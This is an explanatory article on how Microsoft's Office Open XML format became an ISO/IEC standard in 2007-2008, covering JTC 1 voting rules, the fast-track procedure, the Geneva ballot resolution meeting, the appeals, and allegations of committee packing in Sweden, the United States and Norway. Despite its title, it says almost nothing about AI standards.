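# The OOXML dispute and corporate influence over AI safety standards

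## How does a text become an international standard, and who votes on it?

Office Open XML (OOXML) is a file format for text documents, spreadsheets and presentations that Microsoft developed for its Office programs. In 2007 and 2008, standards organisations from 87 countries voted on whether to make it an international standard, first rejecting it and then approving it. Opponents complained that Microsoft and its partners had packed committees and put political pressure on governments. JTC 1, the committee in charge of the vote, is also the parent committee of the group that writes international standards for artificial intelligence. A company's influence over such a vote depends first on who holds the votes and how they are counted.

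### Why a voluntary standard can bind

A technical standard is a published specification that different makers and users agree to follow, so that, for example, a file from one program opens in another. International standards are voluntary, and no firm breaks the law just by ignoring one. But a firm can have little choice if it sells to governments, because a government that writes a standard into its tenders shuts out every supplier whose products do not conform. This mattered for OOXML because a rival format, OpenDocument (ODF), had become an international standard in 2006. In *Office XML Loses Initial ISO Vote*, the industry analyst Helm (2007) expected approval to put Microsoft's formats on a par with ODF and help the company answer critics of Office in the public sector.

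Whether a standard counts as international matters in trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments, with some exceptions, to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. A code of good practice attached to the agreement puts a similar duty on national standards organisations, and ISO/IEC (2019) gave them guidance on it in Guide 59. A WTO committee has named six principles for deciding whether a standard is international, including openness, transparency, and impartiality and consensus. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, the procedural rules exist to safeguard those principles. A credible complaint that one company had captured a vote would therefore weaken the standard's claim to be international.

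Lawmakers can also refer to a standard in a statute or regulation. Following the standard then becomes either a legal duty or the easiest way to prove that one has met a legal duty. ISO told reviewers on the cover of a draft guide put to a vote in 2019 that they may have to judge a draft by its potential to become a standard that national regulations refer to.

### The organisations and their members

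ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a network of national standards institutes. It covered 157 countries when it announced the OOXML result (ISO, 2008). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets standards for electrical and electronic technology. In 1987 the two agreed to handle information technology together through a Joint Technical Committee, JTC 1. Numbered subcommittees do most of its work. SC 34 handles document formats, and SC 42, created later, writes the AI standards. At the time of the OOXML vote, JTC 1 followed its own Directives, which it had reissued in April 2006 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2006). It now follows the general ISO/IEC rules plus a supplement, a recent edition of which is the *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (ISO/IEC, 2024).

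Countries, rather than companies, join JTC 1. Each is represented by one national body, such as ANSI for the United States or BSI for the United Kingdom, and each national body has one vote whatever the size of the country or its industry. Participating members, or P-members, may vote on all JTC 1 business and are required to do so. Under the 2006 Directives, a P-member that failed to vote on a final draft got a reminder, and if it did not respond, it dropped to observer status for at least twelve months. Observing members, or O-members, could attend meetings, comment and receive documents, but had no vote in the committee's own business. An O-member could apply to the JTC 1 secretariat to become a P-member, and the membership clause set a waiting period only for bodies that had lost P-member status through inactivity.

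O-members normally had no vote, but when a text came up for final approval as an international standard, every national body of ISO and IEC could vote on it, including those with no part in JTC 1. For OOXML that meant bodies from 104 countries, according to ISO, of which only 41 were P-members.

Outside organisations could take part as liaison members, without a vote. Category A was for those that contributed actively to most of a committee's work, category B for those that only wanted to follow it, and category C for those that contributed to a particular working group or project. Category A also carried the right to submit a finished text for the fast track, which would matter a great deal for OOXML. Ecma International, an industry association for information technology, had category A status.

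### From an employee to a national vote

In an invented example, an engineer at a software firm finds that a draft standard would force the firm to rewrite a product. Her employer has a seat on the mirror committee, the national committee that follows the international one and decides how the country will vote. Competitors, customers, a university and a ministry also have seats. She drafts comments and argues that the country should vote no unless the text changes. The committee discusses the comments, drops some, and looks for a position all members can accept. If it cannot find one, the majority decides in this example. The national body then casts the country's single vote and attaches the remaining comments.

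The same engineer may also sit in an international working group as an expert nominated by her national body. Under the JTC 1 Directives, she should, where possible, speak in line with the national position, and she must say whether she is giving that position or her own view.

Each country mostly decides for itself how to form its position, including how many firms sit on its mirror committee, how they join and what majority they need. The Directives urged members to reach "a single national view-point" before taking firm positions abroad, but left the method to them. *My ISO job* (ISO, 2020), a handbook for delegates, requires them to consult their national stakeholders before plenary meetings, and according to ISO's account of its voting stages, each country bases its vote on stakeholders' comments on the draft. A firm with offices or business partners in many countries can therefore seek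 influence in many of these committees, and a handful of new members can change the position of a small one.

### The ordinary procedure and two shorter ones

In the ordinary procedure, JTC 1 writes the text itself. Under the 2006 rules, a proposal for new work normally needed the support of a majority of the subcommittee's P-members, and at least five of them had to commit to taking part. A working group then produced working drafts until one was fit to register as a committee draft. National bodies had at least three months to comment on each committee draft, and at least four on the last one. New drafts followed until the text had what the Directives called "substantial support". A final draft then went to all national bodies for a two-month vote on the text as it stood. If the vote failed, the project went back to the working-draft stage.

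The process could take years. A subcommittee had to act on a project only if it had gone two years without reaching the committee stage, or three years from its first committee draft without reaching the final vote. An objector had several chances to change the text before anyone had to accept or reject it as a whole.

Under the fast track, a P-member or a category A liaison could send an existing standard "from any source", unmodified, straight to a vote as a draft international standard (DIS), skipping the earlier stages. The proposer judged which standards were suitable. The argument for this shortcut is that another organisation has already done the drafting. A Microsoft employee wrote in the company's *Explanation of the ISO "Fast-Track" process* that the fast track is open only to a text that the submitting organisation has already reviewed and approved as a standard.

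ODF had gone through a related procedure, the publicly available specification (PAS) route, which was open to consortia without liaison status. A consortium first applied for recognition as a submitter, and the P-members voted on the application over three months, judging among other things the consortium's willingness to cooperate and its handling of intellectual property. Recognition initially lasted two years. Each text then needed an explanatory report on its quality and the consensus behind it, followed by a six-month vote. The approval tests were the same as for a fast-track text, but there was no separate month for national bodies to raise contradictions. Ecma did not need a new vote on its fitness as a submitter, because its existing liaison status was sufficient.

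### The fast track as it stood in 2007

A fast-track submission went first to the Information Technology Task Force (ITTF), the joint ISO and IEC office that administered the votes. The ITTF checked with the JTC 1 secretariat that JTC 1 was the right committee for the text and that the text was in no "evident contradiction" with existing ISO or IEC standards. The national bodies then had 30 days to point out any contradictions they saw.

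The secretariat of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34 noted in *Overview of Fast Track Process from Subcommittee Perspective* (2006) that "contradiction" had no formal definition. The Microsoft employee read the word narrowly, giving the example of a wireless standard that interferes with another by using the same frequency. OOXML could not contradict anything in that sense, because a program can support two document formats side by side. A broader reading would also cover a new standard that does the same job as an existing one.

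The difference mattered less after February 2007. Until then, an alleged contradiction had to be resolved before the ballot could start. JTC 1 then changed the clause. *Fast Track approval anyway* (2007), a post to a mailing list of OASIS, the consortium behind ODF, quotes the new wording. The ITTF and the secretariat now had to try their best to settle the matter within three months. If they found that the text had to change, it counted as withdrawn, and if they reached no resolution, the ballot went ahead. The writer, an opponent, thought this made the phase "a toothless waste of time". The new wording does support the main point, that a national body could no longer hold up a text indefinitely by insisting on a contradiction.

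The timing of the change alone is weak evidence that anyone rewrote the rule for OOXML. The change came a few weeks after the review of OOXML had closed, but ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34 had already mentioned a ballot on changes to the fast track in October 2006, two months before Ecma submitted OOXML.

The five-month ballot came next. A national body could approve the text as written, disapprove it while giving technical reasons and the changes that would make it acceptable, or abstain. Under the rules, a body that would approve the text if certain faults were fixed was supposed to vote no, and could switch to yes once it was satisfied. *Yes, No, Abstain*, an unsigned guide that pointed readers to campaign papers against OOXML, urged national bodies to follow this rule and warned that comments sent with a yes vote might not be considered. The warning is less well supported than the voting advice,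 since the Directives provided for a meeting to consider "any comments" on the draft, whichever way the commenting body had voted.

That meeting, called the ballot resolution meeting, could not be held until at least two and a half months after the comments went out. National bodies that had voted no had to send a delegate. Before the OOXML meeting, its convener, Brown (2007), explained in *Frequently Asked Questions regarding DIS-29500 Ballot Resolution Meeting* that the delegates would agree on changes to the text but would not vote on the standard itself. ODF had needed no such meeting because every national body that voted had approved it.

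The last step was a 30-day period in which national bodies could change their votes, and it had less basis in the rules than the other steps. Under the 2006 Directives, the text went to publication if it met the approval tests "after the deliberations" of the meeting, and clause 13, on the fast track, set no period after the meeting for changing votes. In 2006 the SC 34 secretariat had taken this to mean that positions at the end of the meeting were final, so a body with objections needed to attend. A year later Brown told the national bodies that they would have 30 days after the meeting to switch freely between yes, no and abstention, for any reason, whether or not they had attended. Alan Bryden and Aharon Amit, the chief executives of ISO and IEC, defended the arrangement in a 2008 memo, reproduced in Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals*, as a way to give each body a fair chance in a controversial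 case. In practice it moved the decision from the meeting back to the mirror committees for another month.

The fast track was quick even when it included every step. In its 2006 overview, the SC 34 secretariat estimated it would take nine and a half to twelve and a half months, not counting the periods with no time limit.

### Counting the votes

A draft international standard had to pass two tests at once.

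Among P-members: yes / (yes + no) ≥ 2/3

Among all national bodies: no / (yes + no) ≤ 1/4

Abstentions appear in neither formula, and they still do not count under the later ISO/IEC general rules. They mattered only for turnout. A vote failed if more than half of the P-members had not voted, and a P-member could meet its duty to vote by declaring an abstention. Andrew Updegrove, a standards lawyer and critic of the OOXML process, told journalists who had asked about the count that for a sponsor an abstention is "the next best thing" to a yes (Updegrove, 2007, *The ISO/IEC Voting Process on OOXML Explained (and What Happens Next)*).

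A hypothetical ballot supports his point. Thirty P-members and twenty other national bodies vote. The P-members split 19 to 11 in favour and the others 18 to 2, and the text fails both tests. Each of the other rows in the table changes one thing about this ballot.

| Ballot | P-members, yes–no | Yes share (needs 66.7%) | All bodies, yes–no | No share (limit 25%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
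| As first cast | 19–11 | 63.3% | 37–13 | 26.0% | Fails |
| Two P-members go from no to abstention | 19–9 | 67.9% | 37–11 | 22.9% | Passes |
| One P-member goes from no to yes | 20–10 | 66.7% | 38–12 | 24.0% | Passes |
| Three O-members that vote yes become P-members first | 22–11 | 66.7% | 37–13 | 26.0% | Fails |

In the second row, the text passes without a single new supporter. Rearranging the formulas shows why. The first test requires yes ≥ 2 × no among P-members, and the second requires yes ≥ 3 × no among all voters. Each P-member that votes no must therefore be offset by two yes votes from P-members and three yes votes overall. If that member abstains instead, the sponsor no longer needs those votes, and persuading it to vote yes would add only one more vote to each count. A sponsor therefore gets most of the benefit of winning over an opponent just by getting it to abstain.

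An abstention has the same effect on the vote count whatever the reason for it, and a mirror committee may have good reasons to abstain. It may be split, or it may lack confidence in its own technical review, in which case the Directives recommended abstaining.

Under these thresholds, blocking a text also takes fewer votes than passing it, provided the opponents actually vote no. If all fifty bodies in the example vote yes or no, the sponsor needs at least 38 yes votes, including at least 20 from P-members. Eleven P-members can block the text by voting no, and so can any 13 national bodies, even if all 13 are O-members and all 30 P-members vote yes. Upgrading friendly O-members, as in the last row, raises approval among P-members to exactly two thirds but doesn't reduce the 13 votes against.

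## What happened to OOXML between 2005 and 2008?

Most businesses already used Microsoft Office in 2005, so an international standard mattered to Microsoft mainly for its sales to governments, some of which were starting to require open formats. In a text that Updegrove published in *The CONSEGI 2008 Declaration* (2008), state IT officials from six countries wrote that many of their countries had committed substantial resources to ODF, partly because of its ISO status. Nicos Tsilas, Microsoft's senior director of interoperability, accused IBM and the Free Software Foundation of lobbying governments to mandate ODF and shut out other formats. IBM did campaign against OOXML, so both sides had commercial interests.

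### Ecma's committee

In late 2005, Microsoft submitted about 2,000 pages of documentation for its Office formats to Ecma, more than a year after the European Union had asked it to standardise the formats. That December, Ecma set up a technical committee, TC45, chaired by two Microsoft employees. A 2008 memo by the chief executives of ISO and IEC, reproduced by the legal news site Groklaw, lists Apple, Intel, Novell, Toshiba, BP, the British Library and the US Library of Congress among the other members. The committee's task was to write a standard "fully compatible" with the formats Microsoft had submitted, so members could ask for better documentation or extra features but had little room to ask for a different design.

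Over the following year the text grew to about 6,000 pages, compared with 867 for ODF. Tim Bray, a Sun Microsystems employee who later joined the Canadian delegation in Geneva, wrote in *BRM narrative* (2008) that Microsoft people did most of the editorial work. Ecma approved the text on 7 December 2006. Two months later, Microsoft said in an open letter that IBM had cast the only dissenting vote among 21 members.

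The plan to use the fast track was already known. At a meeting in Seoul that May and June, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34 (2006) had appointed a liaison to TC45 because it expected to handle a fast-track submission of OOXML.

### The first ballot

Ecma submitted the text on 20 December 2006, and the 30-day review for contradictions began on 5 January 2007. Twenty national bodies replied. Opponents of OOXML mainly objected that ISO and IEC already had a standard for office documents. Ecma answered that ISO and IEC standards often overlap and that the two formats met different needs. The ITTF and the JTC 1 secretariat concluded that only the national bodies could settle the matter and opened the ballot on 3 April.

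By 2 September, 87 national bodies had responded, with 51 approving the text, 18 disapproving and 18 abstaining. OOXML failed both tests for approval. Among the P-members that voted yes or no, 17 of 32 (53%) were in favour, well under the required two thirds. Across all national bodies, 18 of 69 such votes (26%) were negative, just over the 25% limit.

Bray and Microsoft both described the margin as narrow. It was narrow on the second test, which OOXML would have passed with one fewer vote against it, but passing the first would have required five P-members to switch from no to yes.

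Of the 51 bodies that approved the 6,000-page text, 18 sent comments with their votes and 33 sent none. Brian Jones of Microsoft expected about 10,000 comments in all, many of them duplicates. Edge (2007), in *OOXML loses a battle*, could not see how a committee would deal with so many in a week-long meeting.

### Six weeks to read the replies

There were 3,522 comments. Microsoft's *Narrative of the ISO/IEC DIS-29500 BRM Meeting* (2008) explains that Ecma grouped them into 1,027 distinct issues and wrote a proposed response to each. All but 154 of the responses offered a change to the text. Ecma delivered the responses, about 1,600 pages in total, on 14 January 2008, six weeks before the ballot resolution meeting.

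The meeting would be manageable only if national bodies could settle most points beforehand. Jason Matusow, a standards director at Microsoft, claimed in the company's *The Open XML Ballot Resolution Meeting (BRM) Was An Unqualified Success* that Ecma had dealt with many issues to the satisfaction of the bodies concerned before anyone travelled to Geneva. In one of the accounts that Updegrove collected in *What Just Happened?* (2008), Jones said that Ecma had held four conference calls a week for two months.

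Antonis Christofides, a Greek delegate, recalled that his group had received only the responses to Greece's own comments, about 80 in all, and barely had time to glance through them. The delegates learned in Geneva that they should have studied all 1,027 responses. Christofides did not know whether Ecma or the Greek national body was at fault, but thought it made no difference because the group could not have read a thousand responses anyway.

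### Five days in Geneva

The meeting ran from 25 to 29 February 2008. According to Updegrove's *Showdown in Geneva* (2008), more than 100 delegates from 32 countries attended, along with a delegation from Ecma and officials of ISO and IEC. The convenor, Brown, had announced in November that press and observers could not attend, and that discussion would be out of order unless it could end in an instruction to the editor.

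Brown called on the countries in alphabetical order. Each could object to a response and propose an alternative. If a proposal needed more work, the interested delegations rewrote it outside the room, often bringing it back after reviewing it with Microsoft's staff. Most proposals then passed by consensus. When the meeting voted, each country had one vote, whether P-member or O-member, and a simple majority decided.

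The delegates made some large changes. They split the standard into four parts and separated "strict" features, meant for general use, from "transitional" ones needed only to carry over old Microsoft documents. OOXML stored spreadsheet dates as serial numbers, but 33 national bodies had asked for the existing ISO date format. A German proposal to adopt that format passed by 19 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions.

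At this pace the meeting could not finish. South Africa's national body later calculated that 40 hours of meeting time allowed less than two and a half minutes per response. As Bray understood the rules, only changes that the meeting approved would be made, so running out of time would have discarded hundreds of corrections. On Wednesday the delegates spent at least half a day looking for a solution, then voted 29 to 0, with 2 abstentions, to use a written ballot.

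On Thursday each delegation received a form listing the responses that the meeting had not yet decided. Delegations could approve, disapprove or abstain on each response, or mark only some and give a single default answer for the rest. In Friday's count, 825 of these responses were accepted and 13 were not. The meeting had already handled the other 189.

### How much did the delegates discuss?

By Updegrove's count and South Africa's, the delegates individually discussed and decided only 6 or 7% of the responses. Microsoft's narrative puts the share at 18% by describing all 189 responses as "deeply discussed". Updegrove concluded from the edited meeting notes that the delegates had discussed and voted individually on 63 of the 189, and had adopted the other 126 in a single block as minor editorial corrections. South Africa counted 67 individually discussed responses. Some others received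 partial attention, in groups that ran out of time before they could report back.

Opponents also overstated their case. Updegrove's first report presented the written ballot as a failure for OOXML because only 6 of the 32 delegations had chosen "approve" as their default answer. Four had chosen "disapprove", 18 had abstained and 4 had refused to register a vote. A delegate who signed as Inigo objected in a comment on *Showdown in Geneva* that most countries that abstained by default had also voted on individual responses, and some had voted on all of them. Updegrove then amended the post to say that a default abstention was not a rejection.

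The approval rate of almost 99% is still poor evidence of agreement. Six delegations approved by default and four disapproved by default, so a response would pass by 6 votes to 4 if no other delegation expressed a view. Rob Weir, an IBM employee on the US delegation, reported that many responses were decided 6 to 5 or 7 to 6, without discussion.

Delegates disagreed about how this affected the text. Bray thought it was sensible to approve Ecma's responses unseen, because most of them improved on the original wording even when they were imperfect. Frank Farance, who led the US delegation, pointed out that nearly every response the meeting discussed had needed editing, and he expected hundreds of defects among the rest. In Farance's own field, some of the proposed changes would have been worse than no change. Inigo argued that the discussed responses were not a fair sample, because countries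 had brought up the ones that most needed work. That weakens Farance's estimate but does not resolve the problem, because several delegations had further objections that they never got to raise.

Denmark reported that the meeting had approved all its comments, while Malaysia found most of its technical concerns unresolved. Jesper Lund Stocholm, a Danish delegate, defended the written ballot as the best of several bad options and stressed that the delegates had chosen it themselves. Brown complained that Updegrove's report contained "surprising inaccuracies" about the vote and the rules governing it. Before the meeting, Brown had advised that if time ran out, a national body that found the outcome inadequate should disapprove the standard.

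Much of the criticism was compatible with Stocholm's defence. Bray praised nearly everyone involved, including Microsoft's staff, but called the process "irretrievably broken" because nobody could revise 6,000 pages in the time available. Yoon Kit Yong, a Malaysian delegate, said Brown was not at fault and blamed Ecma for choosing the fast track. By Wednesday the written ballot was probably the best option left. The more serious mistake was the earlier decision to put a text of this size through a procedure that allowed only one short meeting for corrections.

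### The second count

SC 34 published the meeting's resolutions on 6 March, and national bodies had until midnight on 29 March to change their votes. They had no consolidated text, so they had to work from the original draft and a long list of edits.

On 2 April ISO and IEC announced that OOXML had passed. According to ISO, enough national bodies had withdrawn their disapproval or changed it to approval to meet both tests.

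| Test | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members in favour | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| Negative votes, all national bodies | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

### Four appeals

National bodies had two months to appeal, and those of South Africa, Brazil, India and Venezuela did so.

In its appeal, South Africa alleged three breaches of the JTC 1 Directives. It said that officials had held no open meeting on the alleged contradictions. It also said that the written ballot had made countries sign "a blank cheque" for changes they had not discussed, and that O-members' votes had been wrongly counted. The third complaint was that the secretariat had not distributed the final text within a month of the meeting. South Africa was also concerned that large multinational organisations could influence many national bodies and produce block votes. It wanted a new vote on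 about 794 undiscussed responses, and a rule requiring countries to take part in JTC 1's work for some time before voting on fast-track texts.

Brazil called the Geneva meeting inconclusive. Its delegates had prepared a proposal on how Microsoft's older binary files map to the new format. They postponed it until Friday at the request of the convenor, Brown, who then refused to hear it for lack of time. They noted that Ecma's representatives had given half-hour speeches earlier in the week. Brazil also found that the official results listed several responses as accepted, though its delegates remembered the meeting rejecting them in a block. It asked JTC 1 to cancel the result and start again under the ordinary procedure.

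India complained only that it could not decide whether to appeal against the content without the final text, and it wanted the deadline extended until it had received it. Venezuela, which had voted yes with comments in September, now argued that the text was too long and complex for the fast track, and that multinationals on either side of a proposal could crowd out technical discussion. It asked JTC 1 to send OOXML back to the committee-draft stage.

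Bryden and Amit, the chief executives of ISO and IEC, recommended stopping all four appeals. In their memo, as reproduced by Groklaw, they rejected two partly on formal grounds. They said that Brazil had no right to appeal because it was only an O-member of JTC 1, and that India had requested a remedy unrelated to the decision under appeal.

Bryden and Amit's answers on the substance vary in strength. On contradictions, they replied that the officials could use their judgement about whether to hold a meeting, and that all national bodies had received the objections along with Ecma's replies. The clause that South Africa itself quoted supports them, since it says only that a meeting "may be convened". Brazil relied on an older, stricter wording of the clause. According to a comparison listed in *What Just Happened?*, the edition of the Directives that replaced this wording became current on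 5 April 2007, two days after the ballot opened. Bryden and Amit did not address which version applied.

They conceded that the meeting had not followed the usual rule that only P-members vote, but argued that the rule did not apply because the meeting belonged to neither JTC 1 nor SC 34 and was open to all 87 bodies that had taken part in the ballot. Brown had also told national bodies three months in advance that everyone present would vote. Weir believed that letting everyone vote decided the outcome of more than 100 responses. If so, it affected the content of the standard, but it did not directly affect the March count, which applied the P-member test separately.

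The complaint about missing documents was half right. South Africa and Venezuela wrote in May that they had received no final report of the meeting, but the document register of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34 lists the resolutions and notes on 6 March and a report by Brown and the project editor on 17 March. The final text, however, was late. Bryden and Amit called this complaint "correct but irrelevant", arguing that national bodies were supposed to decide from the original draft and the agreed edits. The dates give their argument some support, since a text delivered on the last permitted day would have arrived just as voting closed.

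Their weakest answer was to the complaint that national bodies had too much to analyse in too little time. They wrote that each national body had to judge this for itself, and that the bodies had done so by voting. A body that felt rushed could have voted no, as Brown had advised. But the appellants were objecting that many votes rested on inadequate review, and citing the votes does not answer that objection.

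The appeals then went to the management boards of ISO and IEC, whose members could let them drop or set up a conciliation panel. In August the two organisations announced that the appeals had "failed to garner sufficient support", as quoted in *ISO/IEC reject the appeals against OOXML* (2008), a notice from NISO, an American standards organisation for libraries and publishing, so no panel examined the complaints. The only official assessment came from the heads of ISO and IEC, whose joint office, the ITTF, had administered the vote. The rules support their assessment on several points, but it was not an independent review.

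### The declaration and publication

None of the four national bodies pursued its appeal further. Soon afterwards, officials of state IT organisations from Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba and Paraguay signed a joint protest, *The CONSEGI 2008 Declaration*, at a conference in Brasília. India, the fourth appellant, did not sign it. The declaration accuses ISO and IEC of bending the rules for OOXML and regrets that no conciliation panel heard the appeals.

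The signatories spoke for government agencies that use standards, not for the national bodies that vote in ISO. They announced that they would reassess how far to rely on ISO and IEC, and that no one could any longer assume their governments would consider a standard for use just because ISO/IEC had approved it. They did not promise to reject OOXML. The announcement hurt Microsoft, but only to a limited extent.

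ISO and IEC cleared the standard for publication on 15 August 2008. In September SC 34 decided to maintain it directly, although Ecma had proposed to do so itself. The revisions had moved the standard away from the format Office then used, and NISO expected that Office would take some time to adopt the new version. ISO and IEC published the standard as ISO/IEC 29500:2008 in November.

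## How did companies try to win the national votes?

Companies did most of their campaigning over OOXML in the national mirror committees. Most accounts of that campaign come from people with a stake in the result. Rob Weir, who counted the new members of the US committee, worked for IBM, and Andrew Updegrove's law firm represented OASIS. Microsoft's standards staff wrote most of the replies. The most reliable evidence is therefore what a company admitted about itself, or what people in both camps described the same way.

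### Sweden's late joiners

A working group at the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) had discussed OOXML for six months, and most of its members seemed likely to reject it. But on 27 August 2007 the group voted yes, by 25 votes to 6 with 3 abstentions, according to The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007).

The membership had changed just before the vote. FFII, a group that campaigned against OOXML, counted 23 new members at the meeting and identified about 20 of them as Microsoft partners. Linux Magazine's *Allegations of Microsoft Influencing Vote on OpenXML in Sweden* summarises FFII's account, in which none of the 23 had attended an earlier session and 19 had applied after 23 August. If all of the roughly 20 partners voted yes, the remaining votes split about 5 to 6. Some opponents had also walked out. One of them, the consultant and free software advocate Marcus Rejås, recalled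 that many of the partner companies signed up only as the meeting began.

Joining was cheap. A small company paid 2,000 kronor for general membership and 15,000 for a place in the working group, according to The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007). For 20 companies, that comes to 340,000 kronor, or about 45,000 dollars at the exchange rate The Local used.

Microsoft admitted that an employee had emailed partner companies that they were "expected" to join SIS and vote yes on 27 August. They would pay their own fees but could look forward to "market assistance" and extra support from Microsoft. Klas Hammar of Microsoft Sweden called the email badly worded and said that the company did not buy votes. Jason Matusow wrote in Microsoft's blog post on the Swedish vote, *Open XML*, that the email had gone to two partners and broke company policy, and that the employee had told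 both within hours to disregard it. Microsoft's Swedish managers then reported the matter to SIS themselves. Matusow maintained that the email had not affected the vote.

Microsoft gave differing accounts of what the employee had offered. Matusow mentioned marketing activities and support, while Tom Robertson, who ran Microsoft's standards work, told Computerworld that the offer had also included money. BetaNews compared the two versions in *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) and asked why Microsoft would promise partners support they already received as partners. Robertson implied that no money had changed hands, and there is no evidence that any did.

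Matusow also confirmed that Microsoft's Swedish team had contacted partners and encouraged them to join. This recruiting is as well established as the email, and it probably mattered more, because about 20 partners turned up and only two companies had received the offer.

SIS annulled the vote on 30 August for a different reason. It had information that one participant had voted more than once, although its rules gave each member of the project one vote. SIS did not name the participant, but OS2World (2007), which translated the press release, guessed that it was Microsoft because the company had sent three people to the meeting. One extra vote could not have changed a result of 25 to 6, but it broke the rules, whereas joining at the last minute did not. SIS had no time to hold a new vote before the international ballot closed on 2 September, so Sweden abstained. SIS later tightened its rules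 on who may vote.

### Nineteen new members on the US committee

In the United States, a technical committee called V1 reviewed OOXML for INCITS, the organisation that prepares American positions on information technology standards. V1 was to recommend a position by 17 July 2007, and INCITS's executive board would then cast the US vote.

V1 grew from seven voting members at the start of the year to 26 when it voted on 13 July. Updegrove (2007), in *How the Game is Played*, quotes Weir's figures, according to which 16 of the new members had joined in the last month and 14 of those voted to approve OOXML with comments. Of the seven original members, all but Microsoft voted against approval.

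Other accounts support these numbers. In the blog post *OOXML* (2007), a V1 member with no stake in ODF counted 19 newcomers over several months, 14 of whom voted yes, and thought this looked "like ballot-box stuffing". Doug Mahugh, who represented Microsoft on V1, gives the official tallies in the company's post *US technical committee reaches deadlock*. A motion needed two thirds of the yes and no votes to pass.

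| Motion | Yes | No | Abstain | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve with comments | 15 | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| Abstain with comments | 11 | 15 | 0 | 42% |
| Disapprove with comments | 10 | 15 | 1 | 40% |

Microsoft was the only original member in favour, so the other 14 votes for approval came from organisations that had joined that year. The motion would have passed with two more votes in favour.

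It is unclear from the numbers why the newcomers joined. Weir described them as largely Microsoft business partners. Mahugh said they brought expertise V1 had lacked. As late as May, Microsoft and the software company Mindjet were the only members with any experience of implementing OOXML, and most comments on the text arrived after that. When eWeek asked Robertson whether Microsoft was stacking the vote, he pointed to a fast-growing community of companies interested in the format. Weir and Mahugh could both be right, because a partner that builds products on Microsoft's formats has practical knowledge of OOXML and a commercial reason to support it. The newcomers were also a mixed group. A membership list that a reader posted under Updegrove's article includes a US defence agency and the Washington State Archives, along with Oracle and Red Hat, which competed with Microsoft.

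Meeting by teleconference made it easier for V1 to add voting members quickly. In an email that a reader quoted under Mahugh's post, the chair of SC 34 explained that V1 had once met only in person, so attending two meetings usually took about six months. By 2007 it was holding frequent teleconferences, and new members qualified to vote much sooner.

The new members prevented V1 from recommending disapproval, but they could not get it to recommend approval. The US vote in favour came from the executive board, which had failed to pass a resolution for OOXML earlier in August. Computerworld reported that four members switched from no to yes at the board's next attempt, including GS1, the organisation behind product barcodes. The final count was 12 to 3 with 1 abstention, according to Microsoft's *Final US OOXML Voting Result* (2007). Nobody has shown that Microsoft recruited the members that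 switched.

### How Norway's no became a yes

Norway voted no in September 2007 and attached twelve comments. On 28 March 2008, a day before the deadline for changing votes, its mirror committee met to decide whether the Geneva meeting had done enough to justify a yes. Geir Isene, who attended, counted 19 members against approval and 5 in favour, but Standard Norge, the national body, voted yes.

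According to the committee's chairman, Steve Pepper, the members agreed that two of Norway's comments had satisfactory answers and two did not, but they could not agree on the other eight. The Standard Norge vice-president in charge then sent most of the members out. Joho the Blog's *Norwegians take to the street to protest ISO standard*, which is based on Pepper's account, says that three administrators and four technical experts stayed behind and could not agree either. *Norways OOXML "yes" vote was down to ONE person*, which summarizes Pepper's account, adds that the vice-president then sent out the experts, found that the two remaining colleagues also disagreed, and made the decision alone.

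One of Standard Norge's reasons, quoted by Isene, was that OOXML would "be improved to better accommodate the users' needs" once it was an ISO/IEC standard. It also maintained that the revisions had dealt with Norway's comments. According to a reader's summary of its press release, in a comment on Updegrove's *OOXML Woes Continue as Norway Files Protest with ISO* (2008), Standard Norge also argued that more respondents had favoured OOXML than opposed it in a consultation the previous August. On that view, the people at the March meeting were only some of the stakeholders Standard Norge had to consider.

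The last reason has some force, because the committee had grown from six or seven members to about 30 during the dispute and was not a neutral panel of experts. Critics writing in digi.no stressed that every member from before OOXML opposed approval, but even if all seven were in the room, at least 12 of the 19 opponents must have been newcomers. The August consultation is still a poor reason for changing the vote, because Norway had voted no after it and the respondents could not have known what the Geneva meeting would change. As for the comments, the same critics counted nine that the revisions had ignored, two they had partly addressed and only one they had fully resolved.

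Pepper asked ISO to suspend the Norwegian vote and called for the trade ministry to investigate. Nineteen members of the committee confirmed his description in an open letter and asked ISO to record Norway's vote as a no (Venn, Aas and colleagues, 2008), but the yes stood. In September, 13 of the 23 remaining members resigned, according to iTnews' *Norway ISO members walk out over OOXML* (2008). The article gives the earlier split as 21 to 2, with only Microsoft and the oil company Statoil in favour. Isene's count is more reliable, since he was there and it fits the 80% that Pepper reported at the time.

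Participants documented the overruling in detail and Standard Norge defended it openly, but Microsoft's part in it is only alleged. Linux Magazine's *Experts leave Norwegian Standards Committee because of OOXML* reports that the members who resigned complained that Standard Norge had given more weight to letters, presumably influenced by Microsoft, than to its own committee. Even if Microsoft did prompt the letters, the vice-president could have weighed them differently.

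A less well-documented dispute arose in Poland. One technical committee rejected OOXML, but the standards body invalidated its vote and gave the proposal to a second committee, which approved it. A member of the Polish Linux community attributed the transfer to a reorganisation of the standards body, an explanation at least as plausible as outside pressure.

### Seats and agendas

A company can also benefit if its opponents have no seat, or if the chair rules their arguments out of order. The evidence for this in the OOXML case is weaker.

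In the best-known story, Microsoft representatives at a meeting of the Portuguese committee reportedly argued that Sun Microsystems, a leading supporter of ODF, could not take part because the room did not have enough chairs. Groklaw, which opposed OOXML, published the account, and the technology site Ars Technica repeated it, so the story has only one source. Portugal approved OOXML with comments. Eleven companies, including IBM, joined open-source groups in asking the economy ministry to investigate the vote.

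In Switzerland, the chairman of the national committee excluded arguments about licensing, economics and politics, and the Free Software Foundation Europe filed a formal objection. Critics also saw a conflict of interest, because the secretary general of Ecma, which had submitted OOXML, chaired the parent committee. EDRi's *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures* (2007) reported a complaint from the Swiss Internet User Group that many Microsoft partners had joined shortly before the debate. After complaints about procedure, the Swiss committee reportedly voted a second time and again approved OOXML with comments.

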